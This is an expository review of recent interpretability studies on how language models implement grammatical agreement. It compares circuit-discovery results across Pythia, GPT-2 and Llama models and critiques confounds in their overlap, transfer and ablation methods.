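Two different circuits can implement the same rule. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used sentences that differed only in how common their words were in Pythia's training text to search for circuits. They found 75 circuits for copying a sequence of words and 75 for agreement. Each set of 75 came from five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with five conditions per model and three separate samples of sentences per condition.

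The agreement sentences began with phrases like "The curtains near the scaffold", in which the two nouns always differed in number. The main comparison used three conditions, with rare, medium-frequency and common nouns matched for length.

A circuit in this study is a set of *edges*, the connections that carry one component's output to another. The search takes the edges one at a time and replaces the signal on each with the signal from a sentence whose subject has the opposite grammatical number, such as "The curtain near the scaffold". If this hardly changes the model's prediction, the search discards the edge.

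The search can find different circuits even when the model works the same way. Suppose two edges carry the same information and either is enough. If the search discards one, little changes, but the other then becomes essential and stays in the circuit. A small difference between samples of sentences can determine which edge is discarded.

The agreement circuits kept about 90% to 94% of the full models' accuracy on average. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed a circuit's edges and kept everything else, accuracy fell below 1%. They then compared circuits in two ways. *Overlap* is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. *Transfer* measures whether the edges that set a circuit apart are useful only for its own sentences. It starts with the edges that the three conditions share, adds the rest of one circuit, and compares the gains in accuracy:

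transfer = gain on the other conditions / gain on the circuit's own condition.

If the added edges raised accuracy from 50% to 90% on their own condition and from 50% to 88% on the others, transfer would be 38/40 = 95%. The results were as follows:

| Model | Average number of edges | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 94% |
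| Pythia-160m | 99 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 99% |
| Pythia-410m | 133 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 94% |
| Pythia-1b | 151 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 96% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 386 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 98% |

In Pythia-1.4b, a circuit for rare nouns and a circuit for common nouns had an overlap of 0.54. Repeating the search with new sentences from the same condition gave an overlap of 0.59, so most of the difference came from the search. A researcher with one circuit of each kind might have taken that difference as evidence that the model handles rare nouns differently. Each circuit's edges also worked almost as well on the other conditions. Only in Pythia-410m did circuits work reliably better on their own condition, by 1.9 percentage points.

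The best summary of these circuits was the set of edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions, which recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The edges that appeared in all five did much worse. This fits the explanation that some edges are interchangeable, because a route that the search sometimes replaces with another won't appear in every condition.

To check that the transfer test could detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues applied it to a case where they knew the mechanisms differed. They trained small transformers on a task whose first token determined whether to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorized table. In six of the networks, disabling attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but not recall, and disabling the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. The circuits for the two procedures had an overlap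 of 0.21, and transfer was about −6%, meaning that the added edges were slightly harmful.

The agreement result does not show which rule the models follow. The nearest-noun rule gets every sentence in the study wrong, so it can't explain the circuits' accuracy, but the first-noun rule gets every sentence right. All the conditions also have the same structure, so a more informative comparison would test whether circuits transfer between "The guard near the doctors" and "The guard said the doctors near the clerk".

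Even perfect transfer between those sentences would not show that the model uses the same rule for both. The search keeps or removes each edge for all word positions at once. A head that copies the number of the first noun in one sentence and the second noun in another may therefore use the same edges both times. Structural and linear rules differ mainly in which position the number comes from, so both could produce the same circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect this kind of specialization by position.

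Results also depend on whether researchers list components or the edges between them. In the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues first tested only the edges shared by all conditions. When they restored every outgoing edge from the same components, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. Two circuits made of the same heads may therefore look more complete, and more alike, than the edges between those heads justify.

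### Circuits that fail on other versions of a task

Changing word frequency alters a task only modestly. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks: identifying who received an object, remembering which object is in which box, adding numbers and continuing a repeated sequence. None of the tasks involves agreement, but agreement researchers face the same question of whether a circuit found on one version of a task explains what the model does on another.

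Rai and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured each circuit's *faithfulness*, which is 1 if the circuit reproduces the full model's preference for the right answer and 0 if it does no better than a model with every component ablated. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on the other version than that version's own circuit, by more than chance could explain. Of the 136 pairs of versions, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86, and in neither direction for 7.

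If a circuit found on one version of a task works on another version, but the reverse fails, that is weak evidence of different mechanisms, because one version may need everything the other needs and something more. In one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but the circuit for two numbers did not work for three.

Agreement should produce the same asymmetry. After "The guard", the model predicts the verb at the subject's position, so a circuit found with such sentences might lack a head that moves the subject's number to a later position. That circuit would then fail on "The guard near the doctors", even if the model followed the structural rule for both. A missing head is a less likely explanation if a circuit found with the longer sentences also fails on the short ones.

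Overlap again predicted transfer poorly. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for the seven pairs that transferred in neither. Together, the two studies suggest a stricter standard for claiming that two circuits are different mechanisms. The two circuits should differ more than circuits found by repeated searches on the same kind of sentence, and each should fail on the other's sentences.

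#### Two mechanisms in one circuit

The opposite error is to mistake two mechanisms for one. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B using a mixture of addition problems and questions about boxes, in equal parts:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit and the box circuit each failed on the other's task, so the model evidently handles the two tasks differently. The circuit from the mixture did well on both, and its scores gave no sign that it combined two mechanisms. The combination showed in its edges, where 28% appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither.

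A search for an agreement circuit could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model used the nearest noun when the subject came right before the verb, and the first noun when a prepositional phrase came between them. A search on a mix of sentences beginning "The guards" and "The guard near the doctors" could return one circuit containing both shortcuts. That circuit would be faithful on all the sentences, and researchers could easily mistake it for a single structural mechanism.

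As a remedy, Rai and colleagues group the examples by which edges matter most for each one, then search for a circuit in each group. In the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction, the groups largely separated the two versions without labels. In four of the seven, the groups' circuits also clearly worked on different versions. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The method is therefore better for suggesting that a dataset contains two mechanisms than for showing that it contains only one.

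### Structural and positional grammars

If structural and linear rules used separate parts of a model, researchers could look for each kind of part directly. Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) looked for such parts in six models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*. They adapted a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, in which German speakers judged sentences in Italian and Japanese, which they did not know. The participants did better with sentences that followed a real grammatical rule than with sentences that followed an invented rule about word positions.

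For the models, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues wrote three structural and three positional grammars in each of English, Italian and Japanese. A prompt gave ten sentences labeled as following or breaking a rule, and the model then had to judge a new one. The table shows the English grammars and the accuracy of the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, where guessing gives 50%:

| Grammar | Follows the rule | Breaks the rule | Accuracy |
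|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statement | a woman reads a chapter | a woman reads chapter a | 96% |
| Statement inside another | "Sheela thinks that" plus an ordinary statement | the same, with the last two words swapped | 98% |
| Passive | a chapter is read by a woman | a chapter is read by woman a | 96% |
| "Doesn't" as the fifth word | a woman reads a doesn't chapter | a woman reads a chapter doesn't | 81% |
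| Reversed word order | chapter a reads woman a | chapter a reads a woman | 61% |
| Question word second to last | did a woman reads a when chapter? | did a woman reads a chapter when? | 62% |

Across the six models, accuracy was reliably higher on structural grammars in English and Italian, but not in Japanese.

To find the units responsible, they estimated how much the model's judgment would change if each unit's activity were replaced with its activity on the other sentence in a pair. They kept the top 1% of units for each grammar. Units kept for one structural grammar tended to be kept for the others too, but much less often for positional grammars. The positional grammars shared few units even with one another, so this result alone does not show a separate mechanism for linear rules.

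They then ablated each set of units to test whether it mattered only for its own kind of grammar. Ablating the structural units lowered accuracy on structural grammars more than ablating the positional units did, in all three languages. On positional grammars, ablating the positional units lowered accuracy more on average, as they had predicted. But that difference was not statistically reliable in any language, so the evidence for specialization comes only from the structural grammars.

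The design made the other direction difficult to test. Accuracy on many positional grammars was already near chance, so ablation could not lower it much. The combined set of positional units was also about twice as large as the structural set, and the researchers ablated only enough of it to match the structural set's size, which left about half of the positional units working.

#### A cue in the last word

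The structural grammars have a more basic problem. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues made every incorrect sentence in them by swapping the last two words. In English, all of the incorrect sentences end in "a" or "the", and none of the correct ones do. A model could therefore judge all three grammars perfectly by checking the last word, without grouping any words into phrases. The Italian sentences have the same cue. In Japanese, the correct sentences end in a verb and the incorrect ones in a particle, a short word that marks the role of the phrase before it.

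Familiarity is a more likely explanation than the last word for why models did better on the structural grammars. The correct structural sentences are ordinary English, while the positional rules require sentences that nobody would say, and sometimes the rule-breaking version looks more normal. For example, "Chapter a reads a woman" breaks the reversal rule but contains the ordinary phrase "a woman". The last word cannot explain the difference, because it also reveals the correct answer in the English positional grammars.

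The conflict is sharpest in an Italian grammar where the first article must match the gender of the last noun. Under this rule, "un donna legge un capitolo" ("a woman reads a chapter") is correct because "capitolo" is masculine, and the normal Italian sentence, with the feminine "una donna", is incorrect. The six models scored between 38% and 51%. The prompt asked whether each sentence was grammatical, so a model that answered according to real Italian would have got these sentences wrong.

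This is the only grammar in the study that directly tests agreement with a word's own noun against agreement with a noun chosen by position. Even here, a model can give the normal answer without using structure, because "una" comes right before "donna".

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues recognized that their units might respond to familiar language instead of structure, so they repeated the experiment with invented words, as in "a wug ungos the snorfle". The units found with structural sentences in English overlapped strongly with those found with invented structural sentences, and ablating the English units also lowered accuracy on the invented sentences. This is good evidence that the units do not depend on familiar nouns and verbs. But the invented sentences kept "a" and "the", and the structural ones kept the usual English order of articles, nouns and verbs. The rule-breaking version was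 "a wug ungos snorfle the", so the last word alone was still enough to tell the two apart.

A better comparison would use the same sentences for both kinds of rule and change only which ones are labeled correct. "The guard near the doctors is here" would be correct under the structural rule, and "The guard near the doctors are here" would be correct under the nearest-noun rule. Both sentences end in the same word, and a unit that detected misplaced articles would not help with either rule. The model's familiarity with English would still favor the structural rule, so the experiment would also need to check that the model could learn the nearest-noun rule.

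### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) compared grammatical rules with one another instead of with invented ones. They used all 67 sets of sentence pairs in BLiMP and seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each set, they recorded every unit's activity at each sentence's last token and kept the 1% of units whose strength of activity best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

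The method gave stable results. Searches on two halves of the same set shared between 63% and 95% of their units, whereas random selection would give 1%. Setting the units to zero lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Google's Gemma 3, so the evidence that models depend on these units is much stronger for some models than for others.

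Different kinds of agreement shared more units than most other areas of grammar did:

| Area of grammar | Units shared within the area | Units shared with other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these guards") | 69% | 10% |
| Subject and verb | 40% | 9% |
| Pronoun and antecedent ("the guards... themselves") | 23% | 8% |
| Quantifiers | 2% | 3% |

Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category inside the models. They found a similar pattern in Russian and Chinese. Across 57 languages, those with more similar syntax also shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

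These sentences can't settle whether a common set of units for agreement reflects a general structural rule or a collection of shortcuts. Only two of BLiMP's six subject-verb sets distinguish the structural rule from the nearest-noun rule, and none distinguishes it from the first-noun rule. In phrases like "these guards", the words that must agree are adjacent or nearly adjacent, so a model can compare them without finding a subject.

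The token at which units are measured also matters, because by the last token of a sentence the model has usually read the verb and whatever follows it. A unit that separates "The guards is here" from "The guards are here" at the last token may be responding to a mismatch in grammatical number. That signal would be useful under any of the three rules, and equally useful for "these guard". The shared units could therefore be comparing numbers after another part of the model has selected the noun. The overlap between the two circuits in *Sparse Feature Circuits* was similarly compatible with both the structural rule and the first-noun rule.

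Researchers could use BLiMP to test the nearest-noun rule further. They could use the four sets in which the subject is next to the verb to find units, ablate those units, and measure accuracy on the two sets with a noun in between. If accuracy did not fall, the model would probably be using something other than those units when the nearest noun is not the subject. If it did fall, researchers would still need to repeat the test at the position just before the verb, where the model has to use one of the nouns to predict the verb and has not yet processed a mismatch. To distinguish the structural rule from the first-noun rule as well, they would need sentences from outside BLiMP's agreement sets, such as "The guard said the doctors near the clerk are here".
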